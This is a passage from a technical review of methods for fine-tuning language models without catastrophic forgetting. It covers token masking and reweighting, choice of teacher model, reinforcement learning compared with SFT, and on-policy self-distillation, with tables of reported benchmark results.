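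Wu and colleagues point to hallucination. They removed rewrites with a wrong result but did not check the reasoning, so a rewrite could reach the right result through a false step. The model also had to explain reasoning that it might not have produced itself, which is harder for a small model.

Rephrasing lowered the average perplexity for MATH, but the variance rose from 0.81 to 9.28, so some rewrites still contained text that was very unlikely under the model. Without a count of faulty steps, it is unclear how much of the loss came from errors and how much from unlikely wording.

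Rephrasing takes much less compute than self-generation. For Llama on MBPP, rephrasing took 37 minutes of GPU time, while self-generation took 16.8 hours. Rephrasing also works for questions whose answers can't be tested automatically, such as those asking for legal advice. Bad rewrites are hardest for a developer to catch in these cases, so an expert should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals before training.

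### Masking unlikely tokens

Wu and colleagues introduced selective token masking (STM), which keeps the human answers but trains on only part of each one. The starting model first assigns a probability to each token in every answer. Training then ignores the loss on tokens with a perplexity above 2.5. A token with probability $p$ has a perplexity of $1/p$, so this threshold excludes tokens with a probability below 0.4. The excluded tokens stay in the text as context for predicting later ones.

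The threshold removed 22% of the tokens in Llama's MATH answers. With those tokens masked, the human answers raised the MATH score to 33.4% instead of lowering it to 25.8%. Both versions used the same questions, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement.

The benefit also depended on which tokens the researchers masked. When they masked a random quarter of the MBPP tokens, Llama's scores on other tests dropped by an average of 40% in relative terms, slightly more than with no mask. Masking the most unlikely tokens instead almost eliminated the drop. For Gemma 2 2B, a random mask reduced the drop from 38% to 9%, so part of the benefit in that model came from training on fewer tokens.

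A few very unlikely tokens seem to have caused much of the damage. When Gemma was trained on MBPP, a threshold of 1,000 masked only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001, but it reduced the drop in scores on other tests from 38% to 3%. The model's score on the target task was still 11% below its starting level. A threshold of 2.5 eliminated both drops, and a stricter threshold of 1.5 did no better. These trials support using 2.5 for the models tested, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer that exact value.

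Masking does not guarantee improvement on the target task. Gemma's MBPP score stayed at 51.1%. OLMo 2 7B Instruct still lost 6% in relative terms, compared with 12% without masking. The method may work partly by teaching the model very little. The change in Llama's weights had a size of 0.55 with masking and 17.75 without it.

The size of the weight change explains only part of the damage. Training on human and rephrased MBPP answers changed Gemma's weights by almost the same amount (5.7 and 5.8), yet scores on other tests fell by 38% with the human answers and 3% with the rephrased ones. The learning rate also matters. When Wu and colleagues cut it to one two-hundredth of its usual value, Llama trained on unmasked human answers lost only 1.6% on other tests, and its target score rose slightly. Masking may therefore look more valuable in an experiment with a high learning rate than in a carefully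 tuned one.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

A mask discards whatever the unlikely tokens could have taught. Reweighting reduces their influence instead, by multiplying each token's loss by a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\log p_t.$$

Training treats each token's loss weight, $w_t$, as fixed during an update, so the token's pull becomes $w_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the token. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) sets $w_t$ to the current value of $p_t$. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more adjustable version, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR).

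TALR chooses weights that favour low-loss tokens without concentrating on only a few. It does so by minimising

$$\sum_t w_t\ell_t+\tau\sum_t w_t\log w_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The solution is proportional to $e^{-\ell_t/\tau}$, which equals $p_t^{1/\tau}$. For each batch, the software sets $\tau$ to the median of the answers' average losses. A minimum weight keeps every token in the training; *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests TALR as a baseline, uses a minimum of 0.01.

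| Method | Weight | Pull at $p=0.9$ | Pull at $p=0.5$ | Pull at $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| STM | 1 if $p\geq0.4$, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DFT | $p$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| TALR, with $\tau=0.5$ | $p^{1/\tau}$, at least 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

STM fixes its mask before training, while DFT and TALR recalculate the weights as the model learns. Lin and colleagues see this as a natural curriculum, in which hard tokens gain weight as they become easier. *PriFT* (2026), however, reports that under DFT the probabilities of initially likely tokens rose quickly towards one, while those of many unlikely tokens stayed near zero because their small weights kept them from being learned.

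Lin and colleagues tested TALR on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations based on patient notes. At the higher of two learning rates, the average general score was 50.2% with TALR and 38.1% with ordinary SFT, while the medical score was lower with TALR (54.2%, compared with 55.8%). Lowering the learning rate alone protected general scores more than TALR did.

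### Separating uncertainty from conflict

DFT and TALR treat all tokens of equal probability alike. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that this misses an important difference. A model may give the reference token a low probability because it is uncertain and spreads probability over many reasonable options, or because it puts most of the probability on one other token. They call the second case a "confident conflict", as when a model gives "ball" a high probability but the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

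Their method, EAFT, weights each token by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely choices:

$$w_t=\frac{H_t}{\ln 20},\qquad H_t=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v.$$

Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.05. If 19 other tokens each have the same probability, the weight is 1. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the weight is 0.07. DFT and TALR would give the reference token the same weight in both cases.

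Diao and colleagues say that confident conflicts damage other abilities because they create very large gradients. At the logits, though, the gradient is only modestly larger. Its magnitude on the reference token is 0.95 in both examples, and its total length is 1.34 with one strong rival and 0.97 with 19 weak ones. If confident conflicts do much more harm, the reason is more likely to be what they overwrite than the size of the gradient.

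In a pilot experiment, masking tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy almost eliminated forgetting. The researchers then compared the weighting methods on 19,000 correct maths answers written by Qwen3-235B.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct: maths | General | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: maths | General | GLM4-9B: maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
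| Ordinary SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
| TALR | 64.4 | 76.2 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

EAFT scored within a point of ordinary SFT in maths and had the smallest drop in general scores on all three models. DFT and TALR learned less than ordinary SFT on the two Qwen models, and usually protected general scores no better.

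The results were similar in medicine. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about one point on medical questions with either ordinary SFT or EAFT, but its general score fell 4.8 points with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT. When trained to use software tools, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 0.9 points with SFT and only 0.3 with EAFT. Its general score fell 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT, so EAFT reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

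A hard version of EAFT that ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy reduced the maths score to 65.6, below both ordinary SFT and the starting model. Some of the tokens that conflict with the model's predictions must therefore be useful. EAFT also weakens the correction of confident mistakes, which makes it a poor choice for replacing outdated facts, such as the old version of a regulation that has changed.

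### A different ranking in a later comparison

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2026) compared the same methods on three base models, using LoRA and a different set of maths answers, and found almost the opposite ranking.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: maths | General | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: maths | General | Qwen3-4B-Base: maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
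| Starting model | 10.2 | 25.7 | 10.0 | 39.3 | 22.0 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 15.5 | 31.2 | 21.9 | 41.0 | 20.0 | 48.2 |
| DFT | 32.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 45.6 |
| TALR | 28.2 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 33.9 | 46.2 |
| EAFT | 14.4 | 32.2 | 22.7 | 41.7 | 19.8 | 48.4 |

DFT and TALR did far better on maths than ordinary SFT, while EAFT made almost no difference. But every method raised the average general score above the starting model's, so this experiment could not show which one best prevents forgetting. The models were learning to answer questions for the first time, whereas Diao and colleagues trained models that already followed instructions.

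The ranking also changed with the task, so no weighting rule is a safe default across models and tasks. When Li, He and colleagues trained the models on coding examples, TALR beat ordinary SFT by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but trailed it by 5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, where DFT and EAFT also did worse than ordinary SFT.

Li, He and colleagues also identify a limit that these methods share. Their weights are never negative, so they can strengthen or weaken the pull towards a reference token but cannot reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, first trains a LoRA addition in the usual way and then freezes it. Small gates learn how strongly to apply the addition at each token and in each part of the model:

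$$u=Wh+\lambda\,\Delta W h.$$

Here $h$ is the input to one part of the model, $W$ is that part's original weights and $\Delta W$ is the LoRA addition. A gate value $\lambda$ of 1 applies the addition as learned, 0 switches it off, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 strengthens it. Training adjusts the gates only to make the model's predictions more certain. This helps if the model already favours the right answer, but it can reinforce a wrong one.

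SCALE had the best maths averages, from 36.6% to 43.6%. But the researchers trained gates with 42 different ranges for $\lambda$ and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. That selection favours SCALE, so its lead over the other methods is probably smaller than it appears.

### When unlikely tokens carry the knowledge

The main objection to suppressing unlikely tokens is that they can determine whether an answer is correct, as Lin and colleagues' own analysis shows. Models already predicted most tokens in the MedCalc answers easily, yet they performed poorly on the task. One of the few tokens to which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct assigned a low probability was the number in a conversion factor between doses. An error in that number makes the whole calculation wrong, even if the model predicts the rest of the sentence well.

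Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, therefore give unlikely tokens more weight. They begin with a copy of the starting model, which they train as a teacher. A token's weight depends on the loss $\ell_t$ that the original model gives it:

$$w_t=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{\ell_t}{\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over the answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an average loss of 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.6, and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 5.1. The average weight stays at 1.

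The training loss also includes an ordinary SFT term and a penalty, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{start}})$, that discourages the teacher from favouring tokens to which the starting model assigns almost no probability. Finally, a second copy of the starting model, the student, learns to match the teacher's predictions on text the student generates.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Finance: target | General | Medicine: target | General | Law: target | General |
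|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.2 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 61.5 | 50.4 | 75.8 | 51.7 | 82.0 | 53.5 |
| Self-specialised teacher | 59.5 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 56.7 | 80.1 | 58.4 |

The full method kept most of the gain on the target task and cut the drop in general scores to between 0.9 and 2.6 points. To isolate the effect of the weighting, the researchers changed only the teacher's training for the finance task. Giving unlikely tokens extra weight in that training raised the student's finance score from 58.0 to 59.0 and its general score from 53.6 to 54.2.

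This is evidence that emphasising unlikely tokens need not increase forgetting, but the improvement is small. The same starting model's general score on the same tests varies by 1.5 points across the three domains, so a gain of 0.6 could be noise. The student also never trained directly on the reference answers. Applying the same weights in ordinary SFT would increase the influence of every unlikely token, including mistakes and arbitrary wording, with no second stage to reduce it.

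The disagreement is about why a token is unlikely. It may be a fact the model lacks, one of several equally good phrasings, or an error. *InfoSFT* (2026) suggests that training should emphasise a token if an expert would probably write it and the model would not. A single reference answer doesn't show how likely other experts would be to use the same word, so methods rely on indirect signs such as probability and entropy. A developer can get better evidence by inspecting the most unlikely tokens in a sample of answers. Masking or rewording should do little harm if these are mostly opening phrases and layout, but if they are mostly drug doses and statute numbers, masking would remove the facts the model needs to learn.

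### Matching the teacher to the student

A weaker model can learn badly from a stronger model's answers, even when they are correct. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (Motif Technologies, 2025) reports that a model with 12.7 billion parameters scored 51.8% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Adding reasoning traces (written-out working) from seed-oss-36b to its training data raised the score to 63.7%, while traces from the larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%.

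The developers suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from their own model's in detail and structure, but the two sets of traces could differ in many other ways. Still, the result shows that a larger teacher is not always better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports the same pattern on another benchmark. With identical prompts, the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best, at 22.8. The students copied the length of Kimi-K3's reasoning without gaining its ability.

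*TraceForge* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of style. It used two training sets with the same final answers from GPT-6.1-SOL but different reasoning traces. With traces in the style of the student's own model family, the student scored about 60% on two coding tests. With generic synthetic traces, it scored 3.7% and 6.6%. With scores that low, the student may have stopped producing usable code, so the gap probably overstates the effect on its programming ability. In a less extreme comparison, replacing the original teacher's traces with ones in the family's style raised scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points.

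*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by Qwen3-14B, GPT-5-mini and human experts as training data for smaller models. Before training, the smaller models' median perplexity was 10 to 19 on Qwen3-14B's summaries, 14 to 29 on GPT-5-mini's and 34 to 77 on the experts'. Models trained on Qwen3-14B's summaries then covered important arguments best, followed by those trained on GPT-5-mini's and then the experts'. With only three sources, though, other differences between the summaries could explain the ranking.

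Developers can check compatibility before paying for a full training set. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase a sample of questions, then measures the student's loss on the results. The teachers whose rephrasings gave the lowest loss trained the student best, and the test requires no full solutions or training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures compatibility more directly by giving the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often the student can finish it. This can catch solutions that use familiar words but rely on steps the student cannot follow, which a test of wording alone would miss.

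## Does training on the model's own answers prevent forgetting?

Training a model on its own answers usually reduces forgetting if the model keeps generating new ones during training. Answers collected before training reduce forgetting less reliably. Reinforcement learning uses new answers at every step, and in two independent sets of experiments it caused far less forgetting than SFT. But it requires an automatic way to score answers, which many fields lack. On-policy self-distillation requires only example answers, but in some later experiments it lowered scores on the task it was meant to teach.

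### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Reinforcement learning makes the model's better-scoring attempts more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), collects several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. In its basic form, the loss is

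$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore raises the probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. SFT also changes the log-probability of answers, but its answers come from a fixed set and it treats them all as correct.

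Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on three language tasks and one robot task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software call for a user's request). They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

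With either method, changing a setting such as the learning rate can make a model learn more but also forget more, so comparing one model from each would prove little. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, the language models' average score on six general tests stayed almost level as they improved at the new task. With SFT, they reached similar accuracy on the new task only with large drops on the general tests, and the difference between the methods was largest in maths. On the chemistry task, SFT had the same trade-off with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

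The learning rates for SFT ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lower rate would have narrowed the gap. Lin and colleagues' results on medical calculations suggest it might.

### Many ways to be right

Most questions have several acceptable answers, and a model can become accurate by favouring any of them. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the chosen solution lies from what the model already did. Suppose a starting model gives probability 0.6 to correct answer A, 0.1 to correct answer B and 0.3 to wrong answers. Two new models are both always right:

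| | Starting model | Correct answers kept in proportion | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Correct answer B | 0.1 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(new ‖ old) | 0 | 0.36 | 2.30 |

The first model keeps the original 6:1 ratio between A and B, and its divergence is $\log(1/0.7)=0.36$. The second has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. If a developer's reference answers always take form B, the model must change much more to reach the same accuracy.

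Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because the model supplies the answers. If the model samples many answers and the wrong ones are discarded, about six in seven of the rest will be A. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtering produces the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new ‖ old). They also prove that repeatedly training this way converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. The second proof assumes a family of distributions that neural networks generally don't belong to, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

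Their law of forgetting uses the opposite direction, KL(old ‖ new), averaged over questions from the new task. In the table, this would be infinite for both new models, because they give zero probability to wrong answers that the starting model sometimes gave. Real language models never give an answer exactly zero probability. If both models leave 0.01 for wrong answers, and the B model leaves another 0.01 for A, the first model is still closer to the starting model, with a KL(old ‖ new) of 0.78 compared with 3.25 for the B model.

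### Testing the law in a small network

Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any of the five even digits counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

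One SFT version always labeled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any even number for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one. Across about 500 runs per method, a single quadratic curve based on KL(old ‖ new) fitted both methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ in the toy network |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) | 0.96 |
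| KL(new ‖ old) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The change in weights predicted forgetting much less well, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that two versions of Gemma with equally large weight changes forgot very different amounts. KL(old ‖ new) predicted forgetting less closely in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. This may partly be because the divergence was estimated from samples.

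To test whether the divergence causes forgetting or only correlates with it, the researchers changed it directly. For each image, they calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the network's original predictions, then drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. In another test, SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

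SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if the answers it trains on are close enough to what the model would have said. A developer can't calculate the oracle for legal or medical questions, because nobody can list every acceptable answer with its probability. The experiment also used a tiny network, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how a large shift on the new task damages old abilities.

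### Is it the samples or the mistakes?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could each reduce forgetting. It uses fresh samples from the model, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by testing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
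| Answers from the current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers | SFT | SimPO |

Models trained with the two methods in the top row forgot little, while those trained with the two in the bottom row forgot much more. SimPO, which trains the model to prefer a correct answer to another model's wrong one, led to forgetting similar to that from SFT. Training on fresh samples from the model therefore mattered more for preventing forgetting than training on wrong answers.

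Chen and colleagues, who reported the 29-point general drop after training on an arithmetic puzzle, reached the same conclusion by removing other parts of reinforcement learning. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts at the same question. Each table cell gives the target gain, then the general drop, in percentage points. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

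| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
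| Qwen, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE's small drops are weaker evidence than GRPO's because REINFORCE also learned less on every task. GRPO learned more than SFT in three of the six comparisons and forgot less in all six.

SFT also hurt open conversation, most of all after training on the arithmetic puzzle. On AlpacaEval, Llama won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle and 0.0% after SFT on it. A model rarely loses every conversational ability at once, so Llama may have started answering ordinary requests as if they were puzzles.

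### A model with two peaks

The low forgetting was surprising because theory seemed to predict the opposite. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which penalises a model for giving little probability to anything the target produces. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is equivalent to minimising KL(model ‖ target). Minimising this second divergence lets a model concentrate on one kind of answer and ignore others, so reinforcement learning seems more likely to make the model lose old abilities.

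Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain the contradiction. They represented the ideal model as a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model being trained had only one peak, the SFT objective caused less forgetting than the reinforcement learning objective, as theory predicts. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with the SFT objective and by 0.70 with the reinforcement learning one.

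They then gave the model two peaks, one close to the old knowledge and the other some distance from the new task. The SFT objective moved probability out of the old peak to cover the new task, and overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12. The reinforcement learning objective moved the second peak to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. But when the second peak started further away, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

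This suggests that reinforcement learning protects against forgetting best when the model already does something close to the new task. The simulation probably makes this protection look easier than it is, because each peak has its own position and width, while old and new abilities in a real network share weights.

### Why one batch of self-generated answers was not enough

If training on a model's own answers prevents forgetting, it would take less compute to collect them once and use ordinary SFT. Chen and colleagues tested this method, called Self-SFT. They had the starting model answer each question five times, then trained it for two epochs on all the correct answers. The table shows the drop in general-capability scores in points, with KL(old ‖ new) in brackets.

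| Model and task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, instructions | 26.2 (61.1) | 6.9 (52.4) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama, knowledge | 28.9 (48.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama, arithmetic | 24.2 (1,254.7) | 25.3 (796.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, instructions | 6.2 (47.8) | 3.0 (25.0) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen, knowledge | 11.9 (9.2) | 14.0 (3.0) | 0.5 (0.4) |
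| Qwen, arithmetic | 29.5 (846.6) | 19.5 (896.1) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than SFT on another model's answers in three of the six cases and more in the other three. It caused more forgetting than GRPO in all six.

A likely reason is that the answers are on-policy only at the start. After some training, the model would answer differently, but the dataset stays the same. SFT keeps raising the probability of those samples, even when the model already answers the questions correctly. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model failed to reach the target accuracy, even after more epochs.

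Chen and colleagues next tested Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch and is trained on the correct ones. They used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested instruction following and general knowledge. The method matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself. A developer may therefore get most of the protection against forgetting without generating answers at every step.

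The same table shows that KL(old ‖ new) is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But when Llama was trained on general knowledge, Self-SFT had a smaller divergence than SFT and a larger drop. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Training Llama on arithmetic with GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while training Qwen on knowledge with Self-SFT produced a divergence of only 3.0 and a 14-point drop.

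Across all the models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit to divergence would explain only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. A developer can use divergence to compare similar runs on one task, but shouldn't treat any single value as a safe limit.

### Why did Wu and colleagues see less forgetting?

Wu and colleagues also collected Llama 3 8B Instruct's own answers only once, but the model improved slightly on other tests after training on them. Several differences between their setup and Self-SFT could explain this.

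Wu and colleagues trained only on the most predictable correct answer to each question, whereas Chen and colleagues kept every correct answer out of five, including less typical ones. Wu and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which may have limited forgetting. Their coding set for Llama had only 213 problems, while Chen and colleagues used 10,000 to 13,000 questions per task, with up to five answers to each. Training on so few examples gives a model less opportunity to drift.

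Only Chen and colleagues tested safety, and fine-tuning often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their detailed Self-SFT results also come from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than Wu and colleagues' Llama.

The two experiments differed in all these conditions at once, so they don't show which one mattered. Their results are compatible if a short, gentle run on very typical answers keeps the model close to its starting point while a long run on a fixed set does not.

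### On-policy self-distillation step by step

Reinforcement learning and filtered self-generation both need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer with 500 expert answers to legal questions may not have one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method that needs only the example answers. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

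1. The student sees a question $x$ and writes its own answer $y$.
2. The teacher sees the same question with an example answer $c$, and a prompt to respond in its own way.
3. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move a small step towards the student's, typically by 1% to 5% of the gap.

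The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right].$$

The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. In practice, the researchers got the best results by reversing the KL direction at each token while still using text written by the student.

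Suppose the student writes "you must give notice of" and gives "30" a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "60" a probability of 0.3. The teacher has been given an example answer with a 60-day limit, so it gives "60" a probability of 0.95. Training therefore greatly raises the student's probability for "60", but has little effect on the surrounding words if the two already agree on them. Ordinary SFT would also make the student more likely to use the expert's wording throughout the answer.

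The method works only if the teacher gives good answers and stays close to the starting model. The researchers checked both with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use. The model solved 42% of the tasks without an example and 100% with one. KL(new ‖ old), measured from the starting model, was 0.68 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the teacher and 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT. The 0.68 figure is for the teacher that the student learns from, so it doesn't show how far the student had moved by the end of training.

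### What self-distillation achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks. "General" is the average score on six tests. The table also includes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives unlikely tokens less weight, and SFT followed by a repair stage in which the model relearns its original behaviour on general prompts.

| Method | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
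|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT plus repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation had the highest target score and the smallest average general drop on all three tasks. After chemistry training, its score for following instructions fell by more than the average, from 74.3 to 66.8, though SFT lowered it to 35.3. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SFT, because the researchers chose each method's settings for the best target score, without regard to forgetting.

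The method also helped with new facts. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles the model had not seen, about natural disasters in 2025. Self-distillation reached 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, such as which countries needed aid, compared with 80% on both for SFT. The teacher received both the article and the answer. When it received only the article, accuracy on direct questions fell to 75%.

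Both the teacher and the fresh samples contributed. A student trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's answers did better than one trained with SFT on the original examples, but worse than one trained with on-policy self-distillation.

Training this way took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student had to generate an answer for every example. GRPO usually takes even more computation, because it needs several answers per question. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

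A weak model also makes a poor teacher. On the chemistry task, self-distillation scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, but four points higher with the 7-billion version and seven points higher with the 14-billion one. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples to future work. If the teacher follows a wrong synthetic answer, it could pass on the mistake, so the data still needs checking.

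### Failures over several tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation preserved earlier skills across a sequence of three tasks, while SFT lost them. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for a closely related method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), after training Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. In SDPO, the teacher sees a correct solution or other feedback, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions at every token.

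SDPO learned faster at first, raising the maths score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four tasks, though, its maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the starting model's 48.9%. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category.

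It is hard to attribute the result to the method alone because the training settings also differed. SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate and 32 questions per step instead of eight. Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO changed the weights and answers more than GRPO did, but a higher learning rate could have the same effect. A fair test would vary the learning rate for both methods, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did when they compared reinforcement learning with SFT.

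The choice of teacher clearly did matter, because Wang and colleagues varied it while using SDPO throughout. They trained on maths and averaged five tests of maths, science, logic and general knowledge:

| How the teacher changes | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 67.4 |
| Moves 5% towards the student every step | 65.3 |
| Moves 40% towards the student every ten steps | 71.8 |
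| Never changes | 71.9 |
| Becomes a copy of the student every ten steps | 72.9 |

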